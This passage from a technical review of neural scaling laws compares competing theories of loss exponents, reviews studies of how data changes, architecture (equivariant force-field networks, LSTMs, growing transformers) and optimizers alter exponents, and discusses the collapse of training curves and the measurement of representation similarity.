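They then moved toward real language in stages, training models with the same two-layer design at each stage. The simplest text was generated from the frequencies of adjacent word pairs (bigrams). Next came text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and then ordinary web text.

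| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from bigram frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady fall in the size exponent as the data become more complex, while the data exponent stays near 0.5. But nearly all of the fall is between the first and second kinds of generated text, and the later differences are smaller than the scatter between fits, about 0.1. The size exponent for web text dropped to 0.35 when they scaled the initial weights and learning rates in the conventional way, so the exponent depends on the training method as well as the text.

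These results challenge both theories without refuting them. In a random walk, once the current token is known, earlier tokens don't help predict the next one, so the scaling can't come from the growing context that Cagnetta and colleagues describe. All of the reducible loss comes from imperfect use of the current token. Their formula covers this case by setting the exponent to δ, but it doesn't give the value of δ. A power law in the data can therefore produce a scaling law but isn't required for one.

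Power laws without power-law data are consistent with Liu and Gore's theory, but the exponent for data is 0.75 instead of the predicted 1/3. They could reply that each node has about 13 equally likely successors, so no single successor is the most likely and the softmax argument doesn't apply. This reply is less convincing for web text, where the same design gave an exponent of 0.41 and a version with conventional scaling and a longer context gave 0.51. Those models were small and had contexts of at most 100 tokens, so they may not have reached the regime that the theory describes.

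### Changes to the data that keep or lose information

Researchers can also learn what the data contribute by altering them in a controlled way. In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) distinguish reversible transformations, from which the original data could be recovered, from irreversible ones. They argue that a reversible transformation can change the coefficients of the loss law but not α, β or the floor, because any predictor for the original data works equally well on the transformed data if it first undoes the transformation. In experiments on text, images and speech, reversible transformations barely moved the scaling curves.

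However, the proof applies to the best possible predictor, not to a particular network trained by gradient descent. For example, encrypting the inputs with a fixed key is reversible, but a transformer is unlikely to learn from well-encrypted text at the usual rate. Han and colleagues tested gentler changes, such as multiplying the inputs by an invertible matrix. For those changes, the result seems plausible and useful, and it is consistent with both theories. Relabeling the tokens, for instance, changes neither γ nor β because it only reorders the rows and columns of the correlation matrix.

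Irreversible changes did more. Han and colleagues measure the loss of information by ρ, the fraction of the original information about the target that survives, and propose that

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,\rho^{-\nu} + E + \kappa(1-\rho)^{\mu}$$

where ν, κ and μ depend on the type of transformation. Losing information raises the coefficient of the data term, because each example is worth less, and it also raises the floor, because no amount of damaged data can restore what is missing. When they added noise to hospital records and trained models to predict deaths, the fitted floor rose from 2.65 at ρ = 0.75 to 5.14 at ρ = 0.25. The predictions were 2.78 and 4.78, while two older formulas left the floor below 2.4.

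The exponent is harder to interpret. The formula uses the same β for every value of ρ, but the fitted β fell from 0.284 to 0.244 and then 0.193 as the noise increased. Han and colleagues report that their method recovers these exponents to within 3%, but the errors in their results range from about 1% to 6%. More importantly, an exponent that drops by a third as the data become noisier is not fixed by the architecture. Liu and Gore could again answer that noise makes the correct predictions less peaked. That would fit their theory, but it would also mean that ordinary changes to the data can move a model out of the universality class.

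### Which experiment would separate the theories

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. Early on, while a model's predictions are still flat, the softmax behaves almost linearly and the exponent depends on the data, with values like 0.14 to 0.19. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent changes to 1/3.

This would explain why both groups report good fits, but it has two problems. If separate mechanisms each add a term to the loss, the term that shrinks most slowly eventually dominates. A term that falls as D^{−0.185} should therefore matter more late in training than one that falls as D^{−1/3}, which is the opposite of the proposed order. For the proposal to work, the term due to limited usable context would have to disappear or start to shrink faster. The two groups also measure loss against different quantities. Cagnetta and colleagues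 trained a separate model on each amount of text, with enough compute that only the text limited it. Liu and Gore mostly follow the loss through a single training pass, where the number of steps and the amount of text rise together.

Repeating data would separate the number of training steps from the number of distinct tokens. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, repeated passes over the same text cannot reveal correlations hidden by sampling noise, so the loss on new text should level off at a value that depends on the number of distinct tokens. Liu and Gore argue that steps limit pretraining once the dataset is large and varied enough, so further passes should continue to lower the loss. Comparing ten passes over a billion tokens with one pass over ten billion would show which quantity matters at that scale, but not what sets the exponent.

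A more decisive experiment would keep the architecture fixed and change the statistics of the language. Artificial grammars make this possible because their designers can adjust γ and β separately. With a suitable grammar, they can also calculate the floor instead of fitting it. Suppose two such languages have equally peaked next-token distributions and a β of 0.8, but γ is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. Cagnetta and colleagues would predict exponents of 0.125 and 0.5, provided the network learns quickly within its usable context. Liu and Gore would predict 1/3 for both.

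If data increased a thousandfold, the loss above the floor would fall to 42% of its starting value with an exponent of 0.125, to 10% with 1/3, and to 3% with 0.5. These differences would be obvious even in small models, as long as the models were big enough for data to remain the main limit and trained long enough to reach the peaked regime. The result could also be mixed. If both limits are real and their penalties add, the first language would show an exponent of 0.125 and the second 1/3, because the penalty that shrinks more slowly would dominate in each case.

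## Architectural changes that alter the exponent

Both theories allow different architectures to have different exponents, but neither predicts which design changes would alter the exponent. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report such changes in models of molecules, language models, and transformers that get deeper during training. The exponent rose by about 5% in the smallest case and more than doubled in the largest.

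### Why the advantage grows with compute

Suppose that two architectures share a loss floor E, and that each one's loss above the floor falls as a power law in compute:

$$L_1 - E = A_1 C_1^{-\gamma_1}, \qquad L_2 - E = A_2 C_2^{-\gamma_2}$$

Setting the two losses equal and solving for C₂ gives the compute that the second architecture needs to match the first. Its advantage is the ratio

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\gamma_2} C_1^{\,1-\gamma_1/\gamma_2}$$

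If the exponents are equal, C₁ drops out of the right-hand side and the advantage is the same at every scale. If γ₂ is larger than γ₁, the advantage grows as a power of C₁. With γ₁ = 0.10 and γ₂ = 0.11, it grows by 23% for every tenfold increase in C₁. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) points out that if γ₂ is double γ₁, C₁ has to grow as the square of C₂.

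Researchers can therefore look for a change in the exponent by plotting the advantage against compute. They only have to compare runs with equal losses, so they don't need to know the floor. But a rising line isn't conclusive, because the advantage also grows if the second architecture has a lower floor.

### Rotational symmetry in models of molecules

Chemists train neural networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, because calculating these from quantum mechanics is slow. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces along with it. Some networks have this symmetry built in, so their predictions obey it whatever their weights are, while others have to learn it from examples.

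Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four networks on 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once. In all four, every atom repeatedly updates its own list of numbers using messages from nearby atoms. They differ in how they handle geometry:

- The unconstrained network takes in the relative positions of atoms as plain numbers, with no built-in symmetry.
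- EGNN carries vectors that rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change, and each of its messages depends on four atoms instead of two.
- eSEN carries higher-order tensors, which can describe more complicated directional patterns than a vector can.

| Network | Data exponent | 95% interval | Compute exponent | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
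| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.142 | 0.2 to 79 |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.173 | 0.2 to 63 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.255 | 0.3 to 8.3 |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 0.403 | 0.4 to 3.7 |

With these exponents, halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute for the unconstrained network and 5.6 times as much for eSEN. The exponents for model size rose in the same order, from 0.28 to 0.82. The ordering also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware instead of arithmetic operations, which matters because symmetric networks tend to use hardware less efficiently.

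Encouraging the unconstrained network to learn the symmetry did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty to its loss for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell slightly, leaving the compute exponent unchanged. Each molecule also required six times as much compute. Averaging a trained network's predictions over 32 rotations slightly lowered the coefficient but did not change the exponent. In a separate test with 100 passes over 1% of the data, training on rotated copies prevented overfitting, but the gap to eSEN still widened with compute.

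The weakest part of the comparison is the short range of sizes for eSEN, whose largest model was only about eight times its smallest. Many of the fitted points also come from the same training runs, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, eSEN's interval is far from the others. The networks were also tuned unequally, though not in a way that obviously favors eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each of the other networks, but took eSEN's settings from earlier work because it took a lot of compute to run. A poor setting could still steepen a curve if it hurt small models more than large ones.

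It is less clear how far the result extends. The gap between eSEN and the unconstrained network persisted on a more varied set of molecules, although the exponents could differ there. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that Brehmer and colleagues found larger size exponents for unconstrained models on another geometric task. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried an ordinary transformer, but its loss soon stopped improving, so the study doesn't show whether a well-trained transformer would eventually learn the symmetry.

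Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, fit both kinds of network on crystal data and obtained a data exponent of 0.242 for a symmetric network and 0.052 for a transformer. But they say that the transformers needed ten times more compute to reach adequate losses, and that their results were insufficient to demonstrate scaling. An undertrained network has a nearly flat curve whatever its architecture, so this comparison adds little evidence that architecture changes the exponent.

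### LSTMs and transformers

The two language models for which Hestness and colleagues found equal exponents in 2017 were both recurrent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a recurrent LSTM with two transformers on web text. The modern transformer had current standard components. In the older one, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule with early versions. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the lowest loss at each compute budget of at least 10¹⁶ operations and fitted the result.

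The compute exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. That is a 3.7-fold increase in the ratio, close to the (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or 3.6, that the fitted exponents predict.

Both ratios come from the fitted lines and seem to involve some extrapolation. The transformer's line reaches 3.4 at about 10¹⁵ operations, below the range of the fit. Using the individual training curves instead gives a ratio of 5.9. The LSTM's line reaches 2.5 at about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, but the largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations. The data therefore support a difference in slope more directly than they support the figure of 29.

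Unequal tuning could also have exaggerated the difference, since engineers have spent many more years learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues ran a separate learning-rate search for each architecture, with eight candidate rates at each of 11 widths. They also removed dropout (randomly switching off units during training) from the LSTM's standard recipe, which lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version and had a lower exponent. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive searches at every size might still improve the LSTM's scaling.

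The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence, because the LSTM and the transformers differed in two other ways, either of which might flatten the LSTM's curve. The LSTM's training signal passed back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers could use up to 128. The LSTM also kept one layer at every size, while the transformers grew deeper as they grew wider.

Extrapolating from such a small difference in exponent is risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 compute budgets, all the improvements they considered together gave a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. When they changed the gap in exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

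Exponents from different studies are also hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues note that Hoffmann and colleagues' transformers, trained on different text with a different tokenizer, had a compute exponent of 0.154. That is further from 0.093 than the LSTM's exponent is, so only comparisons within one study can show the effect of architecture.

### Growing a transformer during training

Chen and colleagues found a much smaller change in the exponent, but controlled the comparison more carefully. They tested two changes to a standard transformer. The first, which they call a boundary operator, rescales the residual stream to a standard size at a few points in the network and adds back the output of an early group of layers. The second, growth, starts the network with two copies of its middle group of layers and duplicates each one partway through training. The four copies then learn separately.

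They trained each design at seven or eight sizes on web text, using about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and measured how much more compute the standard transformer needed to reach the same loss.

| Design | Advantage at 10¹⁸ | Advantage at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator and two middle copies | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growing from two copies to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

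The advantage of 1.55 therefore combines several changes. Adding growth to an otherwise identical design contributed a factor of 1.09 at the smaller budget and 1.16 at the larger one. Making the network deeper without the operator gave a constant gain, as did giving the middle copies separate weights instead of shared ones.

The fitted compute exponent was 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the growing one. According to the formula for the advantage, this difference should multiply the advantage by 1.24 when compute increases a hundredfold. The measured advantage grew from 1.30 to 1.55, a factor of 1.19. The gap in loss between the two designs widened from about 3% to about 5% of the loss above the floor.

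A change this small could come from tuning, so Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe for each architecture, including the number of training tokens per parameter and a rule for lowering the learning rate as models grow. When they gave the operator model the standard transformer's recipe, its advantage stayed constant with scale instead of growing. Keeping the learning rate fixed as models grew hurt the standard transformer most, which exaggerated the gains of the other designs. Tuning errors can therefore hide a real difference in exponent or create a false one. The learning-rate rules are also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues fitted them on three small model sizes and extrapolated to larger ones.

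The other concern is the short range of the fits. Over two orders of magnitude, an advantage that rose from 1.30 to 1.55 and then leveled off would look much like one that kept growing. To check, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute in the fits for that design. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast, which makes it less likely that the growing model's own curve levels off early. But the advantage of 1.8 at that compute and the projected advantage of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations both rely on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer.

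Chen and colleagues suggest that the exponent changes because larger standard transformers waste more of their depth. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, so each later layer changes it by a smaller fraction, and larger models usually have more layers. The operator prevents this growth, while adding layers during training avoids spending compute on them early, when the network may not be able to use them. If this explanation is right, the operator should stop improving the exponent when only width increases. Chen and colleagues tested this by fixing the depth at 11 layers, and the operator then gave only a constant advantage. This is stronger evidence than the fitted exponents alone, because an exponent improvement from better general tuning would not obviously disappear at fixed depth.

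### Whether optimizers change the exponent

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, while the newer Muon works on whole weight matrices. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon had nearly identical compute exponents of about 0.05. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 1.55 times less compute, and the variant with 2.01 times less. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in exponent between AdamW and plain gradient descent, although gradient descent was less stable.

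Fits that do not subtract a floor typically give an exponent of 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Such fits can miss small differences between optimizers.

Other measurements differ on whether Muon's advantage lasts as models grow. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a speedup of about 1.4, a frontier-scale result in which Muon needed 52% of AdamW's compute, and a speedup that fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Part of the reason may be how the models were scaled. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Muon's advantage over Adam stayed constant when only width increased but shrank when width and depth increased together.

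Fitting a separate law for each optimizer can also suggest differences that aren't there. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports size exponents of 0.156 for AdamW and 0.186 for Muon, and data exponents of 0.280 and 0.207. At 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted laws predict losses of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon, a difference smaller than the typical error of either fit. The fitted loss floors are 1.73 and 1.81, although a floor that reflects the unpredictability of the text should not depend on the optimizer.

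*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) therefore proposes a more stable law for comparing optimizers. Sharing exponents between optimizers can stabilize a fit, but that fit can't test whether the exponents differ. For language models, most of the evidence suggests that the optimizer changes the coefficient rather than the exponent. The main reason for doubt is the interaction between Muon and depth.

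### New classes or new labels

These results may mean that symmetry and recurrence are relevant in the physicist's sense, so networks that differ in them belong to different universality classes. Symmetry and the range of interactions both affect a magnet's universality class, and attention has a longer direct range than an LSTM's token-by-token updates. The components that Gundlach and colleagues updated in the older transformer would then be nearly irrelevant. The failure of the symmetry penalty is also consistent with this reading, because even a slight departure from exact symmetry is relevant in many magnets. A network that has learned a symmetry only approximately might therefore keep the exponent of an unconstrained one.

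The exponents for molecules don't fit this picture well. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, so a classification by symmetry would put them in one class, yet their data exponents are 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75. Classifying them by the most complex geometric object each one carries, much as physicists count the directions in which an order parameter can point, doesn't work either. GemNet-OC relies on quantities that don't rotate at all, so it should have a lower exponent than EGNN, but its exponent is higher. Raising eSEN's maximum tensor order from 2 to 4 also improved its compute exponent, which looks more like a gradual improvement than a move between a few distinct classes.

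An existing theory predicts that symmetry raises the exponent, but by far less than observed. In that theory, the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions in which the data vary. The molecules average about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three dimensions. That would raise the exponent by about 4%, while eSEN's data exponent is 140% higher than the unconstrained network's. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry probably does more than reduce the dimension, and leave the explanation to future work.

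Recurrence would be easier to test because the state-space model Mamba is also recurrent. If recurrence itself changes the exponent, Mamba should scale worse than a transformer even when both are tuned equally carefully. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest instead that state-space models may share the transformer's universality class.

Alternatively, these classes may be only labels for measured slopes. Gundlach and colleagues treat a 4.5% increase, from 0.089 to 0.093, as negligible, while Chen and colleagues treat a 4.9% increase, from 0.1113 to 0.1168, as a change of exponent. Each description is reasonable given the study's purpose, but anyone sorting architectures into classes by exponent would have to choose a cutoff. Physicists don't need one, because their theory separates even classes with very similar exponents.

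The measured exponents gave a good forecast for the 7.4-billion-parameter model, and the gap between the standard and growing transformers was nearly the same on a second collection of web text. But both results concern architectures whose exponents Chen and colleagues had already measured. None of the three studies predicts the exponent of an architecture that nobody has scaled yet.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) proposes a way to separate the task's effect on the exponent from that of the network and training method. Suppose a task consists of many patterns, and the j-th most important contributes an error proportional to j^(−b) until the network learns it. If a network with budget N has learned roughly the first N^ρ patterns, the remaining error falls as N^(−ρ(b−1)), where b describes the task and ρ describes how quickly a given network and training method learn its patterns. With b =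 1.6, a ρ of 0.25 gives an exponent of 0.15 and a ρ of 0.6 gives 0.36. If the network learns patterns out of order, a ρ of 0.25 allows any exponent from 0.15 to 0.40, so experiments would have to record which patterns the network has learned as well as how far it has progressed.

To avoid circularity, Wang would measure this progress from the network's representations and use it to predict the exponent before fitting the loss. The most demanding version uses two architectures and two tasks, chosen so that each architecture learns the important patterns faster than the other on one task. The architecture with the larger exponent should then differ between the tasks. Wang has proposed this experiment but not run it.

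## Training curves that collapse onto one curve

Most of the exponents discussed so far come from the final losses of many runs. Each run also has a training curve, which shows its loss from start to finish. Larger models train for longer and end at lower losses, so their raw curves don't coincide. But the curves often coincide if one measures progress as a fraction of the run, and the loss above the floor as a multiple of its final value. Researchers call this scaling collapse. Like Guggenheim's plot of fluids, it concerns an entire curve and not only an exponent.

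### Collapse and supercollapse

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compare models through the normalized curve

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x) - E}{L(1) - E}$$

where L(x) is the loss after a fraction x of the run and E is the irreducible loss. Every curve equals 1 at the end by construction, so only the agreement before then is informative.

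They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either the pixels of small images or the moves in chess games. They also trained simpler fully connected networks on an artificial regression task. Within each family, the main experiments varied only the width and increased the amount of data with model size to make the best use of compute. The normalized curves nearly coincided in all three families. With a constant learning rate, the curves differed about as much between model sizes as between random seeds.

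Most large training runs lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule. When the schedule ended at zero, the normalized loss curves of models of different sizes differed by less than a single model's loss varied between random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse, and it held for as much as the last half of training.

Collapse is also a sensitive test of how well a family is scaled. For the chess models, the best amount of data grew as the number of parameters raised to the power 1.02. Using a power of 1.2 made the final losses only slightly worse but clearly separated the curves. In the fully connected networks, using the same learning rate at every width separated the curves even at sizes where the final losses were almost identical.

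### Why two power laws collapse

With a constant learning rate, a run that has used a fraction x of its D tokens is equivalent to a complete run on xD tokens. The standard loss law then describes the whole training curve:

$$L(x) - E = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(xD)^{\beta}}$$

Suppose that N and D minimize the final loss for a fixed compute budget of 6ND.

1. With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less data. This lowers the size penalty by about α% and raises the data penalty by about β%.
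2. At the minimum these two effects cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The final data penalty is therefore α/β times the size penalty, however large the model is.
3. At fraction x, the size penalty is the same as at the end, and the data penalty is x^{−β} times its final value.
4. Dividing by the final loss above the floor cancels the size penalty and leaves

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\beta + \alpha\,x^{-\beta}}{\alpha+\beta}$$

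The expression no longer contains model size or either coefficient. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for Chinchilla, every model's reducible loss should be 1.64 times its final value after a tenth of training and 1.14 times after half.

If D grew as N^{1.2} instead, the data penalty would be a smaller share of the loss in larger models. After a tenth of training, a model a hundred times larger would be at 1.51 instead of 1.64. Training every model for the same multiple of its optimal length preserves the collapse but changes the shared curve. Keeping the number of tokens per parameter fixed works nearly as well for language models because α and β are almost equal. The same hundredfold increase in size would lower the value at a tenth of training only from 1.64 to 1.62.

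This derivation assumes the power laws. Qiu and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if smooth loss curves collapse, the best loss minus the floor must be a power law in compute. So for a constant learning rate, collapse is mostly a more precise view of the scaling law, not separate evidence of universality.

### How the learning rate changes the curve

A decaying learning rate bends the curves away from simple power laws, so their continued agreement needs another explanation. Each training step uses a small batch of data, which makes the gradient noisy. Qiu and colleagues approximate the expected loss as

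$$L \approx L_{\text{noiseless}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\eta\,V$$

where η is the current learning rate and V is the total variance of the gradient, adjusted for the optimizer. As η falls, the second term shrinks and the loss drops. In their measurements, V divided by the reducible loss depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly at all on model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the curves of all sizes by nearly the same factor, and if they coincided before, they still do.

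This model predicted the image transformers' curves well across several schedules, sizes and training lengths, using one fitted constant of 0.21 in place of 1/4. But Qiu and colleagues measured the behavior of V and did not derive it. They also do not explain why V follows the reducible loss when, from a simple argument, one would expect it to follow the total loss.

Supercollapse comes from dividing each curve by the final loss of the same run. If a run's loss is 1% above average late in training and 0.9% above average at the end, the division leaves it only about 0.1% above average. That remaining difference comes from noise added between the two points, which is small when the learning rate is low. Supercollapse is less surprising than its definition suggests, because the definition compares the spread of normalized curves with the noise between unnormalized ones. Dividing every curve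 by the average final loss instead would raise the spread back to about the level of the noise between seeds.

### Collapse in practical model families

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, changing width, depth, batch size and other settings together. In these experiments, the curves collapsed only when three things matched across sizes: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer's timescale. The timescale is the fraction of the run over which AdamW effectively averages its past updates. It depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the amount of data and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The Llama-2 models differed in both tokens per parameter and timescale, and their curves did not collapse.

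The shared curve helps detect faults in training. One run with 1.8 billion parameters began to depart from a smaller model's curve about 60% of the way through training because of a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. Its raw loss did not visibly rise until after 90%. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training curves also collapse for image generators with 60 million to 2 billion parameters.

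Bu and colleagues, at Meta, combined the shared curve with a law for the final loss:

$$L(x) = \big(1-\Phi(x)\big)L_{\text{off}} + \Phi(x)\big(E + a\,C^{-b}\big)$$

Φ is the normalized curve, C is the total compute of the run, and L_off is the constant subtracted before normalizing. L_off was fitted separately and was not required to equal the floor. Training time is counted from the end of an initial period of a few hundred steps. At x = 1, the end of training, Φ is 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary scaling law. At any earlier fraction of training, the loss depends on compute with the same exponent b.

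Their main models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through 2 of the 16 feed-forward blocks in a layer. They used runs with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 1.06% with Qiu and colleagues' normalization.

The same kind of collapse appeared in ordinary transformers and in models that handle both text and images, with up to 14 billion parameters. It occurred with two optimizers, AdamW and a version of Muon. The overall size of the weights also collapsed, as did benchmark scores after a suitable transformation. The weights that route tokens to experts fitted poorly, and different groups of weights could have very different curves.

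The largest test used a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Bu and colleagues fitted the shared curve to smaller models from the same family and to the large model's first three checkpoints. The forecast was within 0.7% of the loss at every later checkpoint. They took the law for the final loss from Microsoft, so the result tests the shape of the curve more than the law's exponent.

The collapse depends on keeping the tokens per parameter, the optimizer and the shape of the schedule fixed. The peak learning rate and weight decay both shrink as one over the square root of the number of steps, although keeping the timescale fixed is enough. The models must also be large enough, for example at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

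The learning-rate schedule has a strong effect on Φ. Bu and colleagues use convex optimization theory to derive a formula in which one term shrinks as the sum of past learning rates grows and another is proportional to the current learning rate. A schedule that decays to zero removes the second term, so the loss drops late in training. The theory gives the form of the curve but doesn't prove that models of different sizes share it, because using the same coefficients for every size is, in their words, "a scale-family assumption rather than a consequence of convexity."

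### An exponent of 0.09 or one-sixth

Bu and colleagues' fit for the mixtures of experts gave a compute exponent of 0.091. Liu and Gore predict 1/6, or 0.167, for all current language models. The difference looks large, since halving the loss above the floor would take about 2,000 times as much compute with the first exponent and 64 times with the second.

However, the fit estimated the floor and the exponent together, and over a short range a change in one can offset a change in the other. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows as the square of model size, so runs from 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters span only a factor of 12 in compute. The table compares the fitted law with one that has an exponent of 1/6 and a floor 0.68 higher, chosen to match the fitted law at both ends of that range. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter and gives both losses relative to the lower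 floor.

| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Exponent 0.091 | Exponent 1/6, higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.683 | 1.683 |
| 4.16 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1.338 | 1.338 |
| 7 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 1.217 | 1.233 |
| 289 billion | 10²⁵ | 0.618 | 0.838 |

Between the two ends, the laws differ by less than 0.01. Even at 7 billion parameters they differ by only 0.016, less than the usual variation of about 0.02 between seeds. The accurate forecast is therefore only weak evidence for 0.091 over 1/6. Using every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because once the shared curve is fixed, the fit reduces each run to a single adjusted final loss.

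The large reducible loss suggests that the fitted floor was low. At 10²² operations, the law gives a loss 1.16 above its floor, while Liu and Gore's fit to Chinchilla, which has a floor of 1.76, gives a loss only 0.37 above it. The studies used different text and tokenizers, so their floors need not agree, but fitting a lower floor generally gives a lower exponent. The law for Microsoft's models has an exponent of 0.177, close to Liu and Gore's prediction, and a floor of 0.696 on a different mixture of test data.

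The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Liu and Gore's time penalty depends on the sum of the learning rates, and they get an exponent of 1/6 by assuming that this sum grows in proportion to the data. In Meta's recipe, the sum grows only as the square root of the data. Liu and Gore's formula would then make the time penalty fall as compute to the power −1/12, or −0.083, which is close to the measured value. But Microsoft lowered its peak learning rate slightly faster than Meta did and obtained 0.177, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

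### One curve for different architectures

These results show that models of different sizes within one family share a curve, but not that different architectures share the same one. Bu and colleagues demonstrate collapse separately for each kind of model, and two families could each collapse perfectly onto different curves. Qiu and colleagues say that different datasets, architectures and training algorithms lead to different curves.

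In the algebra above, the normalized curve depends only on α and β when the learning rate is constant and training lengths are optimal. Two architectures with the same exponents should therefore share a curve even if their coefficients differ, and architectures with very different exponents should have different curves.

Bergsma and colleagues made one such comparison, between two sets of transformers that differed in activation function, vocabulary, context length, training text and the rule for scaling hyperparameters. The curves collapsed "loosely." Both sets were still GPT-2-style transformers, and Bergsma and colleagues divided by the total loss without subtracting a floor, because this gave the best alignment across sizes. (Qiu and colleagues got the best alignment by subtracting it.)

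Normalizing loss curves without first subtracting the irreducible loss can hide a difference in exponents. If one architecture has the Chinchilla exponents and another has α and β both equal to 0.45, their normalized reducible losses differ by 16% after a tenth of training. If the reducible loss is 0.16 out of a final total loss of 1.97, the normalized total losses differ by only 2% at the same point.

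Raw loss curves can also look alike because the models saw the same data in the same order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found similar curves across optimizers and moderate architecture changes after the first 2,000 steps. They also found that switching between these models shifts the loss on different pieces of test text by nearly the same amount, but training on text from another source can break this pattern. If a hard batch is about equally hard for every model, the training curves will rise and fall together even if the underlying trends have different exponents. A fair test of a shared curve would smooth out these fluctuations, subtract a separately estimated loss floor for each architecture, and include designs as different as a transformer and an LSTM.

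## Whether representations converge across models

Two networks could have the same loss curve and still encode their inputs differently. Because the networks' widths and axes can differ, researchers compare relations between inputs instead of individual activations. They give both networks the same n inputs and record how close each pair's representations are in each network. This produces two n × n tables that can be compared entry by entry. If one network processes images and the other text, the first receives pictures and the second receives their captions.

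### Two measures of similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbors that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_k^A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in network A. The table shows an invented case with five inputs and k = 2.

| Input | Nearest two in network A | Nearest two in network B | Shared |
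|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 |
| dog | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| car | truck, wolf | truck, cat | 1 |
| truck | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 |

The networks share 6 of 10 neighbors, so the overlap is 0.6, barely better than chance. If the networks were unrelated, each of network A's neighbors would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being one of network B's, so the expected overlap would be 2/4, or 0.5. Most of the studies in this dispute used k = 10 and n = 1,024, for which the chance overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

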